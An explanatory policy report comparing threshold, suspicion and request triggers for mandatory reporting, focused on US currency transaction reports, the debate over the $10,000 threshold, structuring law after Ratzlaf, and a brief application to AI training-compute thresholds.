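# Threshold, suspicion and request triggers for firms' reports to regulators

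## The three triggers and how to compare them

Governments often need information that only private firms hold. A bank sees its customers' payments, a drug wholesaler sees pharmacies' orders, and a cloud company sees who rents its machines. Many laws require firms to report their customers' activity to the authorities. Each of these laws must specify a trigger, the event that creates the duty to report. The trigger can be a measured quantity passing a threshold, the firm becoming suspicious, or an authority requesting the information.

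American banking law contains all three triggers. The Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), which Congress passed in 1970 and has amended several times, authorizes the Treasury to make banks and other financial businesses keep records and file reports that help to detect money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds as lawful income. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau. According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Treasury founded it in April 1990 to supply investigators with analysis, and gave it regulatory duties in 1994. FinCEN therefore both writes reporting rules and passes the resulting intelligence to the police. About 335,000 businesses and other filers report to it. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* counts 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions and 4.8 million reports of suspicious activity from them that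 year.

### Who decides that information moves

A firm must file a threshold report when a measured quantity passes a fixed level. For example, if a customer deposits $12,000 in cash, the bank must file a currency transaction report (CTR) because the day's cash exceeds $10,000. The report is due even if the teller knows that the customer has just sold a boat. The officials who set the threshold decided in advance what must be reported, so the bank only measures the amount and files the report.

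A firm must file a suspicion report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect wrongdoing. Suppose an account that has only received a monthly salary starts taking in transfers from strangers, and the money leaves for another country the same day. A US bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) if such transactions total $5,000 or more and it suspects a crime, suspects an attempt to evade the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), or can find no reasonable explanation for them. The $5,000 minimum excludes small sums, but above it the report depends on the bank's judgment. The words "has reason to suspect" extend the duty to a bank that failed to draw the conclusion its own records supported.

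Under request-only production, the firm keeps records and hands them over only when an authority decides to ask for them. For example, a detective might already have evidence that a particular person launders drug money and want to know where that person banks. Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets law enforcement agencies ask financial institutions this through FinCEN. The agency must reasonably suspect the person, on credible evidence, of money laundering or terrorism.

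Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, use a pedestrian traffic light to explain the difference between a fixed rule and a firm's judgment. Under a fixed rule, anyone who crosses on red commits an offence, even on an empty road. Under what they call risk-based regulation, the red light is a warning, the pedestrian judges whether it is safe to cross, and the police then have to assess that judgment. With suspicion reports, bank inspectors likewise have to assess the bank's judgment, whereas they can check compliance with a cash threshold by arithmetic.

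A fixed threshold gives firms certainty and treats them alike, but criminals can keep their transactions just below it, and firms must report many ordinary transactions. Discretion lets bank staff use what they know about launderers' tricks, but it also lets one bank report carelessly and another report everything.

### Two errors and the base rate

A reporting system can err by reporting harmless activity (a false positive) or by missing harmful activity (a false negative). A looser trigger usually produces more false positives and fewer false negatives. In its April 2026 proposal to reform bank programmes, FinCEN concedes that no institution can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction (quoted in JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*).

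Public health officials, who depend on doctors and laboratories to report disease, have standard measures for both errors. The CDC, the US public health agency, defines sensitivity as the share of all true cases that the system detects, and predictive value positive as the share of reported cases that are true. The second measure depends heavily on the base rate, or how common the condition is among the people being monitored.

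A small example shows how heavily. A bank has one million customers, of whom 1,000 launder money, a base rate of 0.1%. Its monitoring flags 90% of the launderers and only 1% of the honest customers. That sounds accurate, yet it yields 900 correct reports and 9,990 false alarms, so about one report in twelve concerns a launderer. If b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, the share of correct reports is bs / (bs + (1 − b)f). Changing one number at a time gives these results:

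| Case | Correct reports | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| The bank flags every launderer | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9.1% |
| The false-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47.4% |
| Launderers are ten times as common | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold greatly improves the quality of the reports, while catching every launderer barely improves it. Such large cuts are hard to achieve, however. Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about software that detects computer intrusions. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still raise about one false alarm per hundred harmless events, with rare exceptions near one per thousand.

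Requiring several warning signs at once can still produce many false alerts, as Pollanen (2025) shows in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*. Suppose a system checks 1,000 attributes of each person and flags anyone who matches at least 15, and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching any given attribute. The probability of matching 15 attributes chosen beforehand is about 3 in 10^35. But the system counts any 15 of the 1,000, and an innocent person matches five on average, so the probability of being flagged is about 0.023%, or some 226 false alerts in a city of a million innocent people. Collecting more data with the same cut-off makes the problem worse. With 2,000 attributes, the average rises to ten matches, and the same formula gives roughly 83,000 false alerts. The calculation assumes that matches are independent. Real habits are not, so it illustrates a mechanism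 and does not predict any bank's workload.

Real suspicion reports fit the pattern. Aziani and Nazzari (2023), in *What Suspicious Transaction Reports Actually Capture*, combined data from several Italian institutions and found that about one new report in 19 (roughly 5%) provided relevant information. This figure measures relevance rather than guilt, so the relevant reports can include innocent people and the rest can include criminals.

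A threshold report is not an accusation, so the term "false alarm" fits it awkwardly. The same arithmetic still applies when an official searches cash reports for crime, because if few large deposits are criminal, few reports lead to a criminal. Request-only production avoids this problem because an authority that asks only about people it already suspects works with a high base rate, as in the last row of the table. However, it misses everyone it has no reason to ask about.

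### The parts of detection delay

Detection delay is the time between an activity and when an authority knows of it and can act. Dividing the delay into steps shows where the time goes.

| Step | Threshold report | Suspicion report | Request-only production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The quantity passes the fixed level | The activity gives grounds for suspicion | The authority learns of the activity from another source |
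| 2 | The firm registers the crossing | The firm notices and looks into it | The authority asks the firm |
| 3 | The firm files | The firm files | The firm searches its records and hands them over |
| 4 | The authority reads the report | The authority reads the report | The authority reads the records |
| 5 | The authority acts | The authority acts | The authority acts |

A filing deadline shortens only the third step. South Korean clinics that report bacterial gut infections have seven days from diagnosis to file, and in 2023 they filed only 122 of 10,972 reports late. *Performance of an Electronic Sentinel Surveillance System for Bacterial Gastroenteritis* notes that this figure excludes the time between a patient's first symptoms and detection. That earlier interval can matter more. CDC cites a study of shigellosis, another gut infection, in which officials learned of the typical case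 11 days after symptoms began, long enough for the infection to spread through two more rounds of people.

Small failures at separate steps also add up. Thailand measures its handling of outbreaks against three targets: seven days to detect, one day to notify and seven days to respond. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* found that, across 1,435 events in 2024 and 2025, officials met the detection target in 85% of events, the notification target in 73% and the response target in 83%. They met all three in only 50%, close to the 52% expected if the failures were independent.

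Under request-only production, the authority must first discover the problem itself, and no duty on the firm can speed up that step. A bank may answer a request within a day, but the scheme may have run undetected for years by then, or the request may never come. The later steps tend to go faster, because an investigator is waiting for the answer. A report that a firm files unprompted may have nobody waiting for it. Government agencies ran more than 63.9 million searches of BSA data in fiscal year 2025, but a filed report can sit in the database until a search brings it up. The fourth step then depends again on someone already having a reason to look.

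### Training runs and compute

The same triggers can apply to firms that use or rent out the computing power behind artificial intelligence (AI). A training run produces an AI model. Specialised chips pass large amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform during the run. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes FLOP, an amount of work, from FLOPS, the number of operations per second.

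A training run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each actually performs per second and by the running time in seconds. If 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second for 100 days, the run uses about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, as would 5,000 such chips running for 200 days. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the compute behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run in its figures as of July 2026, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Outsiders often have to infer such numbers. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates a language model's training compute from its scores on standard tests.

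Regulators would prefer to measure what a model can do, but developers often learn that only after training or even after release (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2025). A developer can estimate compute before the run begins, so a threshold such as 10^26 operations can in principle prompt a report in advance. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues add that large runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and that very few companies make the chips. A data centre's operator can also see how many chips a customer uses, when they are used, and how much internet traffic there is, without reading the customer's data.

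Compute, like cash, is only a stand-in for what worries regulators. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, as Heim and colleagues note. Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that developers can copy abilities from an existing model at much lower cost, or improve a finished model's answers by running it for longer on each question. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that training compute should not be used as a threshold on its own, and *Beyond Training* (2026) would keep it as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look.

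### Questions for each case

Cash deposits, pharmacy orders and training runs differ too much for raw totals to be comparable. Five questions make the comparison possible.

The three triggers can be compared by what the firm measures and how closely that tracks the harm. A quantity that a machine can record exactly may be a poor indicator of danger, while a suspicion may track the harm closely but be impossible for an inspector to verify.

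Both customers and firms can game a trigger. Customers can split their activity to stay under a threshold. Firms can report too much to protect themselves, or avoid looking closely at a profitable customer.

Triggers can be compared by how many reports they produce, which determines whether officials can read each report or can only search them. US firms file tens of millions of BSA reports a year. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expected that only a few companies would be capable of the largest training runs, and that each would do one or two a year. An agency could read a report on each of those runs.

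The number of reports that authorities use depends greatly on whether "use" means starting a case or supporting an existing one. Among the investigations that the criminal branch of the US tax agency opened in fiscal year 2025, 66.8% had a main subject who appeared in a CTR, but FinCEN's figures imply that only about 1% began with a CTR.

The delay before information reaches a regulator should usually be measured from the start of the activity, not from the filing deadline. For a bank customer, that is the first illicit deposit. For a training run, it is the first day of computing, because a run can take months to reach a threshold that counts only the operations already performed.

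## Currency transaction reports: a fixed cash amount

Banks, casinos and money services businesses (firms such as cheque cashers and money transmitters) must file currency transaction reports (CTRs). Only notes and coins, including foreign ones, count towards the $10,000 daily threshold, so cheques, card payments and wire transfers are excluded. A bank totals cash in and cash out separately, so a customer who pays in $6,000 and withdraws $6,000 on the same day does not trigger a CTR. A deposit of exactly $10,000 does not trigger one either, because the total must exceed $10,000.

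### How a bank files a report

Suppose a restaurant manager arrives on Monday with the weekend's takings, $14,000 in cash. The filing steps below come from *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress.

1. The bank's software adds up the day's cash, including related deposits at other branches, and alerts staff that the total has passed $10,000.
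2. The teller verifies the identity of the manager, who is handling the cash.
3. The bank records a name, address and identification number for the manager and for the restaurant, on whose behalf the manager is acting.
4. The bank sends the report to FinCEN electronically, as all filers have had to do since April 2013. Treasury regulations allow 15 calendar days after the transaction.

The form has 57 fields. Some, such as gender and industry code, are optional, but FinCEN expects a bank to fill them in if it has the information. An estimated 60% of law enforcement agencies rarely or never use the gender field, and about 75% rarely or never use the industry code.

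FinCEN estimated in 2020 that a CTR takes about eight minutes, and GAO calculated from FinCEN's totals that each one costs the filer about $3.40. Some bankers told GAO that this was reasonable. Others put the cost at $10 to $81 because managers and compliance staff review reports before filing. The 21.5 million CTRs of fiscal year 2025 would cost filers about $73 million at $3.40 each and about $1.7 billion at $81 each. The second total is surely too high, since it applies one of the costliest estimates to every filer.

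FinCEN stores the report in a database that investigators at 464 agencies can search with FinCEN's own tool, which is part of a website called the BSA Portal. Several large federal agencies also download the data into their internal systems, where they can combine it with tax files or border records. FinCEN counted more than 61 million searches by agencies with this integrated access in fiscal year 2025, compared with about 2.5 million through its own tool.

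An investigator typically enters a suspect's name or date of birth and searches every kind of BSA report at once. If the restaurant manager becomes a suspect, the search will bring up Monday's deposit, the account number and the branch.

### Exemptions for routine customers

If a restaurant deposits $14,000 in cash every Monday, its bank will file about 50 nearly identical reports a year. To reduce such reports, Congress told the Treasury in 1994 to create exemptions. Only banks and credit unions can use them, and only for certain customers.

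| Customer | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| Other banks operating in the US, and government bodies | Nothing |
| Companies on the major national stock exchanges, and certain subsidiaries | File a one-time form and review the exemption every year |
| Other businesses that earn no more than half their revenue from ineligible activities | The same |
| Firms that frequently withdraw more than $10,000 to pay US employees in cash | The same |

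The ineligible activities include money transmission, gaming and car sales, which makes ordinary shops harder to exempt. A petrol station may sell lottery tickets and send money transfers as well as sell fuel, and the bank must establish each activity's share of revenue before exempting the station. The stock exchange exemption is simpler but covers few customers. About 6,000 companies are listed on the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq, while nearly 11 million business customers appeared in CTRs in fiscal year 2023.

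Large and regional banks told GAO that they rarely use the exemptions, because exempting a customer takes more time and carries more legal risk than filing. Their choice makes sense, since an unnecessary report costs the bank a few dollars, whereas a mistaken exemption can bring a penalty. Exempting a customer also requires the bank to make a judgment, which applying the fixed threshold does not. About 60% of the CTRs filed over ten years involved a business. Many of those businesses would not qualify for an exemption, but officials at three federal law enforcement agencies, including the Secret Service, told GAO they would support exempting more cash businesses that banks consider low-risk.

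### How many reports the police open

GAO's audit is the most detailed public account of what happens to CTRs after filing. Its auditors obtained records of all 167.5 million CTRs from fiscal years 2014 to 2023 and FinCEN's log of which ones law enforcement had opened or downloaded through the portal. They also collected data from the internal systems of five federal agencies and surveyed all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access to the database. Of the agencies surveyed, 197 (60%) replied. GAO weighted the answers because federal agencies had replied less often than state and local ones.

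Over the ten years, law enforcement accessed about 9.1 million of the reports through the portal, or 5.4%. That figure includes reports from 2023 that had been available for only months. Law enforcement had more time to access older reports, but the share accessed rises slowly, from 5.7% within three years of filing to 6.6% within five and 7.6% within nine.

In fiscal year 2023 alone, law enforcement accessed between 3.9 and 4.2 million of the 167.5 million reports, or less than 3%, through either the portal or the agencies' own systems. The 5.4% covers ten years of access through the portal only, so the lower 2023 figure does not correct it. The 2023 figure suggests that the 5.4% understates total access, because agencies accessed nearly half as many reports in that one year through both routes as they had in ten years through the portal. Nobody has published a ten-year figure that covers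 both routes.

Recorded access is also only a rough measure of whether reports are read. The tax agency's criminal branch, IRS Criminal Investigation (IRS-CI), logs an access whenever an investigator loads a page that contains CTR data, even if the investigator is looking at something else on the page. Portal users can download 5,000 reports at a time without reading any. They can also read a CTR's main details in a list of search results, which the system doesn't record.

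### Whether an unopened report is useless

Police mostly use CTRs to look up people under investigation, so the number of suspects limits how many reports they open. A low opening rate therefore doesn't by itself show that the reports lack value. If a database holds one report on each of a million people, and police investigate 10,000 of them in a year, 99% of the reports will stay unopened even if police open the report on every suspect. The share of suspects who appear in the database is a better measure of its value than the share of reports that police open.

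By that measure CTRs look much more useful. FinCEN's figures for fiscal year 2025 cover five FBI programmes, from public corruption to international terrorism. Subjects in these programmes had about 18,300 CTRs between them, fewer than one for every thousand that firms filed that year. Yet between 15% and 48% of active investigations, depending on the programme, were linked to a CTR or a suspicious activity report (SAR). In GAO's survey, an estimated 96% of agencies had used CTRs in the previous three years, and 91% at least occasionally used them to develop leads in existing investigations.

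Access rates can also overstate usefulness. Police opened 95% of the reports that named more than 500 people or businesses, compared with 5.3% of those that named five or fewer. A report with that many names matches more searches. Officials told GAO that such reports are hard to interpret and tend to produce false matches.

Finding a suspect in the database does not prove that the report helped, either. Many people under investigation for tax crimes run businesses that handle cash, but so do millions of honest people. Testing whether CTRs distinguish criminals would require knowing what share of comparable law-abiding business owners also have CTRs filed on them, and neither GAO nor the tax agency provides that figure. CTRs may still have the more modest use of helping to trace the money of someone already under suspicion.

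Police might also have found the same information elsewhere. An estimated 90% of agencies told GAO that they could have used SARs in place of CTRs, and 64% that they could have done so about as efficiently. The figures for bank records were 91% and 51%. But a SAR exists only if a bank became suspicious, and an investigator can request bank records only after learning which bank to ask. About three-quarters of agencies rated unique account information as very important to a CTR's usefulness. IRS-CI officials added that a CTR may identify the person who carried cash for a business when the bank's own records do not.

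An estimated 75% of agencies said that losing CTRs and relying on SARs alone would harm their work. Their view deserves somewhat less weight because they benefit from reports that banks pay for.

### How inflation lowers a fixed threshold

The Bank Secrecy Act let the Treasury set the reporting threshold, and the Treasury chose $10,000 in 1972 and has never changed it. The original regulation gave little explanation for the amount, and FinCEN could not give GAO any documents explaining it. The figure may have come from a 1945 Treasury rule, which also used $10,000 but let banks leave out transactions they judged legitimate and usual for the customer.

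Ten thousand dollars in 1972 had the buying power of about $72,880 in 2023, so today's $10,000 threshold is as strict as one of about $1,370 would have been in 1972. Because of inflation, a rule that once covered exceptional sums now covers the takings of a busy restaurant, though no official decided to widen it.

If the threshold had kept pace with inflation, firms would have filed at least 90% fewer CTRs in every fiscal year since 2014. Actual filings rose from 12.9 million in fiscal year 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023, an increase of 62%. Inflation contributed to this increase, as did software that catches combinations of deposits tellers used to miss. The shift from cash to cards has tended to reduce filings.

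Even a modest increase in the threshold would eliminate most CTRs, because most of the reported amounts are just above it. FinCEN calculated that doubling the reporting thresholds would have cut the number of CTRs that banks filed in 2018 by 65%, but the number of SARs by only 21%, according to GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). The dollar threshold therefore has much less effect on the number of SARs.

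### What a higher threshold would remove

The best threshold would remove exactly the reports that police never use. GAO counted the reports in each value range and how many of them police opened through the portal between 2014 and 2023. Applying higher thresholds to those counts gives the following results.

| Threshold | Fall in filings | Fall in reports that police opened | Share opened among the remaining reports |
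|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 (actual) | – | – | 5.4% |
| $20,000 | 64% | 59% | 6.2% |
| $30,000 | 79% | 74% | 6.9% |
| $50,000 | 89% | 84% | 7.8% |
| $72,880 | 93% | 89% | 8.5% |

Raising the threshold would remove almost as large a share of the reports that police open as of those they ignore. A $20,000 threshold would shrink the database by nearly two-thirds, but the share of reports that police open would rise by less than one percentage point. The amount of cash is therefore a poor guide to which reports will matter. An estimated 72% of agencies likewise found no difference in usefulness between reports above and below $50,000.

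The case for a higher threshold therefore has to rest on cost. Firms filed about 20 reports of between $10,000 and $20,000 for each one that police opened. Each opened report cost about $68 at FinCEN's estimate of $3.40 per filing, or between $200 and $1,600 at the banks' own estimates. Whether that is worth paying depends on how often an opened report helps solve a case and how often an investigator just glances at it and closes it. There is almost no evidence on this, because only an estimated 13% of agencies track their use of CTRs at all, and very few of those track results.

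The type of filer and customer is a better guide than the amount to which reports police use. In fiscal year 2023 police accessed nearly 10% of the CTRs that money services businesses had filed over the previous five years, but less than 3% of those from banks and credit unions. Reports that named a food shop, restaurant or petrol station made up about 15% of all filings over ten years but 10% of those that police accessed in 2023. Most reports give no industry code, so these shares are approximate. Exempting more of these businesses would probably lose fewer useful reports per filing avoided than raising the threshold would. But shops that take a lot of cash can hide income from the tax authorities, and IRS-CI uses CTRs to find retailers that do.

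GAO recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused CTRs, possibly by raising the threshold or widening exemptions. Before FinCEN chose a method, GAO wanted it to study which reports police rarely open. FinCEN agreed, but IRS-CI objected that a higher threshold would seriously harm its work.

### The tax investigators' evidence

IRS-CI has since published figures to support its objection. According to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), 46.0% of the investigations it opened in fiscal year 2025 had a primary subject with a CTR below $20,000. The median CTR in its investigations was for about $12,000 in cash. In an accompanying statement, the IRS (2026) called the current thresholds a "key indicator of financial crime".

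These numbers show that low-value reports often concern people whom the agency investigates, but a $20,000 threshold would not necessarily have hidden 46% of those people. A business owner who deposits $12,000 one week may deposit $25,000 the next, and the larger deposit would still produce a report. The higher threshold would have hidden only the subjects whose CTRs were all low-value. The published figures do not include their share, which could be anywhere between zero and 46%. Since 66.8% of investigations had a subject with a CTR of some kind, at least 20.8% had a subject whose CTRs were all for $20,000 or more.

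The median is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly two-thirds of all CTRs are for $20,000 or less and even a small random sample would have a low median. Criminals might prefer amounts just above $10,000, but showing this would require comparing the median with that of all CTRs.

A higher threshold would be most certain to harm the roughly 1% of investigations that began with a CTR. Among investigations that IRS-CI based solely on a CTR, 67% to 74%, depending on the period, had a primary subject with a report below $20,000 that combined several transactions. Some of those investigations might never have opened under a higher threshold. In the other 99%, the agency had another reason to start, and a missing CTR would more likely have delayed the agency or deprived it of a lead to an unknown account.

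Officials at Homeland Security Investigations, which pursues smuggling and money laundering, told GAO that a higher threshold could make it harder to prove that a suspect knew about the reporting rule. Prosecutors need that proof against people who split deposits to avoid a report. The current $10,000 threshold is widely known because it has been the same for half a century.

### The campaign to raise the threshold

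In the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, Congress ordered the Treasury to review the CTR threshold and report by January 2022. The Treasury had not finished the review by July 2024. The *STREAMLINE Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill that John Kennedy and eight other senators introduced in October 2025, would raise the threshold to $30,000. Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, supported the bill and told the ABA Banking Journal (2025) that the current rule produces "a flood of data with minimal law enforcement utility". In January 2026, a House committee voted 30 to 24 to advance a similar bill, which would also adjust the new threshold for inflation every five years (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

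A $30,000 threshold is less than half of what inflation alone would justify. Based on the ten-year counts, it would still eliminate about four-fifths of filings and nearly three-quarters of the reports that police opened. Indexing the threshold would stop inflation from eroding it again, but an estimated 51% of police agencies told GAO that future inflation adjustments would hurt their work.

The Treasury can change the threshold without a new law, because the figure is set in its own regulation. Community bankers have asked it to do so, according to Independent Banker's *ICBA, state affiliates urge Treasury to raise SAR, CTR thresholds*. But FinCEN's April 2026 proposal for a wider reform of bank programmes left the thresholds unchanged. On 9 June two Republican leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026), French Hill and Warren Davidson, wrote to FinCEN's director that they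 were "deeply disappointed" by the omission. They cited GAO's figure of 5.4% without mentioning that it covers only the portal. They also wrote that GAO had recommended adjusting the threshold, but GAO had offered this as one option alongside wider exemptions.

Lawmakers from both parties pressed FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, on the thresholds when she appeared before them in July. She answered that the thresholds were "being discussed at the highest levels of Treasury leadership", as Roland reported in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026). FinCEN has meanwhile lowered the threshold to $1,000 for certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico, according to Blankenship's *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (2026). Because police often open reports from such businesses, a lower threshold is easier to defend for them than for every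 bank.

In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that the department was working on higher thresholds that would depend on how long a bank had known the customer. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) describes the aim as easing the burden on community banks. A restaurant with a 20-year-old account might then deposit its $14,000 without a report, while a new customer depositing the same sum would still trigger one. Such a rule would resemble an automatic exemption, and a bank could apply it without having to judge the customer's business, a task that makes the present exemptions unattractive. But an account's age is weak evidence of who controls it now. A launderer could buy an established restaurant and inherit its higher threshold, unless the change of owner made the restaurant count as a new customer.

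## Structuring: splitting cash to stay below the threshold

Splitting cash into smaller deposits, which lawyers call structuring, is an easier way for a launderer to avoid a currency transaction report than buying a restaurant. When a reporting threshold is public, whether for cash or for the compute in a training run, people can work out exactly how much they can do without triggering a report.

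Suppose a drug dealer wants to pay $36,000 in cash into a bank. A single deposit would trigger a CTR, so the dealer deposits $9,000 at one branch on Monday and another $9,000 there on Tuesday, and a friend does the same at a second branch. None of the four deposits exceeds $10,000, and splitting the cash takes only a few extra trips.

### The 1986 offence and the 1987 aggregation rule

Before 1986 no federal law explicitly prohibited structuring. Only the bank had a duty to report, and it did not have to report receiving $9,000. Prosecutors argued that customers who split their cash were concealing facts from the government. Appeals courts disagreed about whether this was a crime, according to the dissent in the Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). In 1983 one court sided with prosecutors against a defendant who had turned about $185,200 of cash into some 21 cashier's cheques.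 Three decisions in 1985 and 1986 went against prosecutors.

Congress closed the gap with the Money Laundering Control Act of 1986. The Act created the offence now in section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, headed *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. The offence depends on the customer's purpose. A Senate committee gave the example of someone who uses $18,000 in cash to buy two $9,000 cashier's cheques, at different banks or on different days. This is a crime if the buyer wants to prevent a report, but not if the buyer has any other reason. Splitting $2,000 into four parts is not a crime either, because $2,000 would not have required a report.

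A criminal penalty may deter customers from splitting cash, but if they do it anyway, the regulator still gets no report. In 1987 the Treasury therefore adopted an aggregation rule, which adds related transactions together before comparing them with the threshold. A bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. Two deposits of $9,000 that meet these conditions count as a single deposit of $18,000, which the bank must report.

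| How the customer splits $18,000 | Must the bank file a CTR? |
|---|---|
| One person, two branches of the same bank, same day | Yes |
| Two people, same bank, same day | Only if the bank knows that both are acting for the same person |
| One person, same bank, two different days | No |
| One person, two different banks, same day | No, because each bank receives only $9,000 |

All four splits are criminal if their purpose is to avoid a report. But someone who deposits exactly $10,000 every business day can put $50,000 a week into one bank without triggering a CTR. Applying the same threshold to weekly totals would trigger reports on that person, but also on every shop that takes in $2,000 in cash a day and opens six days a week.

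The daily rule catches people who don't know about it. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the tax agency, examined 235 suspected structuring files for its report *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). In 87 of them (37%), banks had filed CTRs because several transactions on the same day added up to more than $10,000. Investigators call this "imperfect structuring", and the depositor generally doesn't know the bank has filed a CTR.

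### Ratzlaf and the meaning of "willfully"

The 1986 law defined the offence, but an older clause set the penalty of up to five years in prison. That clause applied to a person "willfully violating" the reporting law, and courts disagreed about whether the person had to know that structuring was illegal.

The question reached the Supreme Court in a case that began with a gambling debt. In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a casino in Reno, Nevada. A week later he returned with $100,000 in cash. Casino staff explained that they had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque, and they provided a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks. The banks also had to report large cash transactions, so he bought $76,000 in cheques, each for $9,500 and from a different bank. The government never alleged that the cash came from crime.

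The trial judge told the jury that prosecutors had to prove that Ratzlaf knew about the banks' duty to report and tried to evade it, but not that he knew structuring was unlawful. The jury convicted him, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four in January 1994.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, started from the wording. Structuring by definition means acting to evade a report, so "willfully" would add nothing if it meant only that. Ginsburg thought judges should be especially reluctant to ignore a word that defines a crime. Appeals courts had also read "willfully" to require a purpose to disobey the law when it applied to other reporting duties.

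Ginsburg concluded that structuring was not so obviously wrong that everyone who did it must know it was a crime. The government had argued that ordinary people do not structure innocently. Ginsburg gave the example of a business owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Other people might structure cash because they fear that a report would attract burglars, or because they want to hide their wealth from a former spouse.

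Justice Harry Blackmun replied for the dissenters that ignorance of the law is normally no defence, and that "willfully" usually means only that people know what they are doing. He argued that the earlier appeals court rulings had not needed to separate knowing about the reporting duty from knowing about the crime, because a bank that deliberately fails to file a report it knows is required must also know that it is breaking the law. With structuring, the bank has the duty but the customer commits the crime, so a customer can know about the duty without knowing about the crime. Blackmun also cited the Senate committee's $18,000 example, in which the only intent required was to stop the bank from reporting.

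Blackmun warned that the decision would make prosecution "difficult or impossible in most cases". Ginsburg answered that juries could infer defendants' knowledge from their behavior. Neither prediction was tested for long, because later in 1994 Congress gave structuring its own penalty clause, without the word "willfully". Since then, prosecutors have had to prove that the defendant split the transactions, knew that banks must report cash above $10,000, and meant to prevent a report.

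The Senate example suggests that Blackmun was right about what Congress had wanted all along. But Ginsburg's worry about fair warning was reasonable, and the Treasury could easily have reduced it by having banks tell their customers that structuring was illegal. It proposed this in 1988 but withdrew the proposal in 1989.

### Seizures from lawful businesses

After 1994, a shopkeeper could commit a federal crime by splitting deposits of honestly earned cash to stay below the reporting threshold, even without knowing it was illegal. The IRS's criminal branch, IRS-CI, could also take the money without charging anyone, through civil forfeiture, in which the government brings a case against the property instead of its owner. Agents need probable cause to seize the money, and to keep it the government must show that a violation was more likely than not.

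TIGTA reviewed how IRS-CI had used this power by drawing a random sample of 306 from the 431 investigations in fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which agents had seized assets mainly for structuring. The auditors dropped five that did not fit and could not classify another 23. In 252 of the remaining 278 cases (91%), they found no evidence that the money came from crime or was part of another crime. Agents established tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the other 231 cases, the government kept $17.1 million, or about $74,000 per case.

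The share of honest people among all who structure may be lower than nine in ten, because the sample left out cases in which structuring was a minor charge alongside drug trafficking or fraud. Some of the owners may also have committed crimes that nobody looked for, because some prosecutors encouraged "quick hit" seizures that settled fast. Even so, if all 23 unclassified cases had involved crime, the lawful share would still be 84%.

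Many of the owners had probably broken the law as Congress wrote it. In 141 of 229 interviews, the owner knew that large cash transactions required a form and admitted keeping below the limit. TIGTA judged other owners' explanations reasonable in 54 cases, for example because an insurance policy limited how much cash the business could carry. In 43 of those, it found no evidence that agents had considered the explanation. Agents conducted 92% of the interviews after the seizure, so the judges who approved the warrants had generally seen a pattern of deposits without hearing the owner's reasons.

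Few owners contested the seizures. Only one of the 252 took the case as far as a judge's decision, and that owner won because the government had missed a filing deadline. Police forces also had a financial interest in these cases. State and local agencies received $24.6 million of the $57.5 million that the government kept from structuring seizures in fiscal years 2012 to 2015.

In October 2014, days before the New York Times reported on the practice, IRS-CI stopped seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with such civil seizures had already fallen from 241 in fiscal year 2012 to 171 in 2014, and they fell to 22 in 2015. The agency later invited more than 1,800 owners to ask for their money back. But it rejected TIGTA's view that it should simply return the $17.1 million, because the law did not require the money to have come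 from an illegal source.

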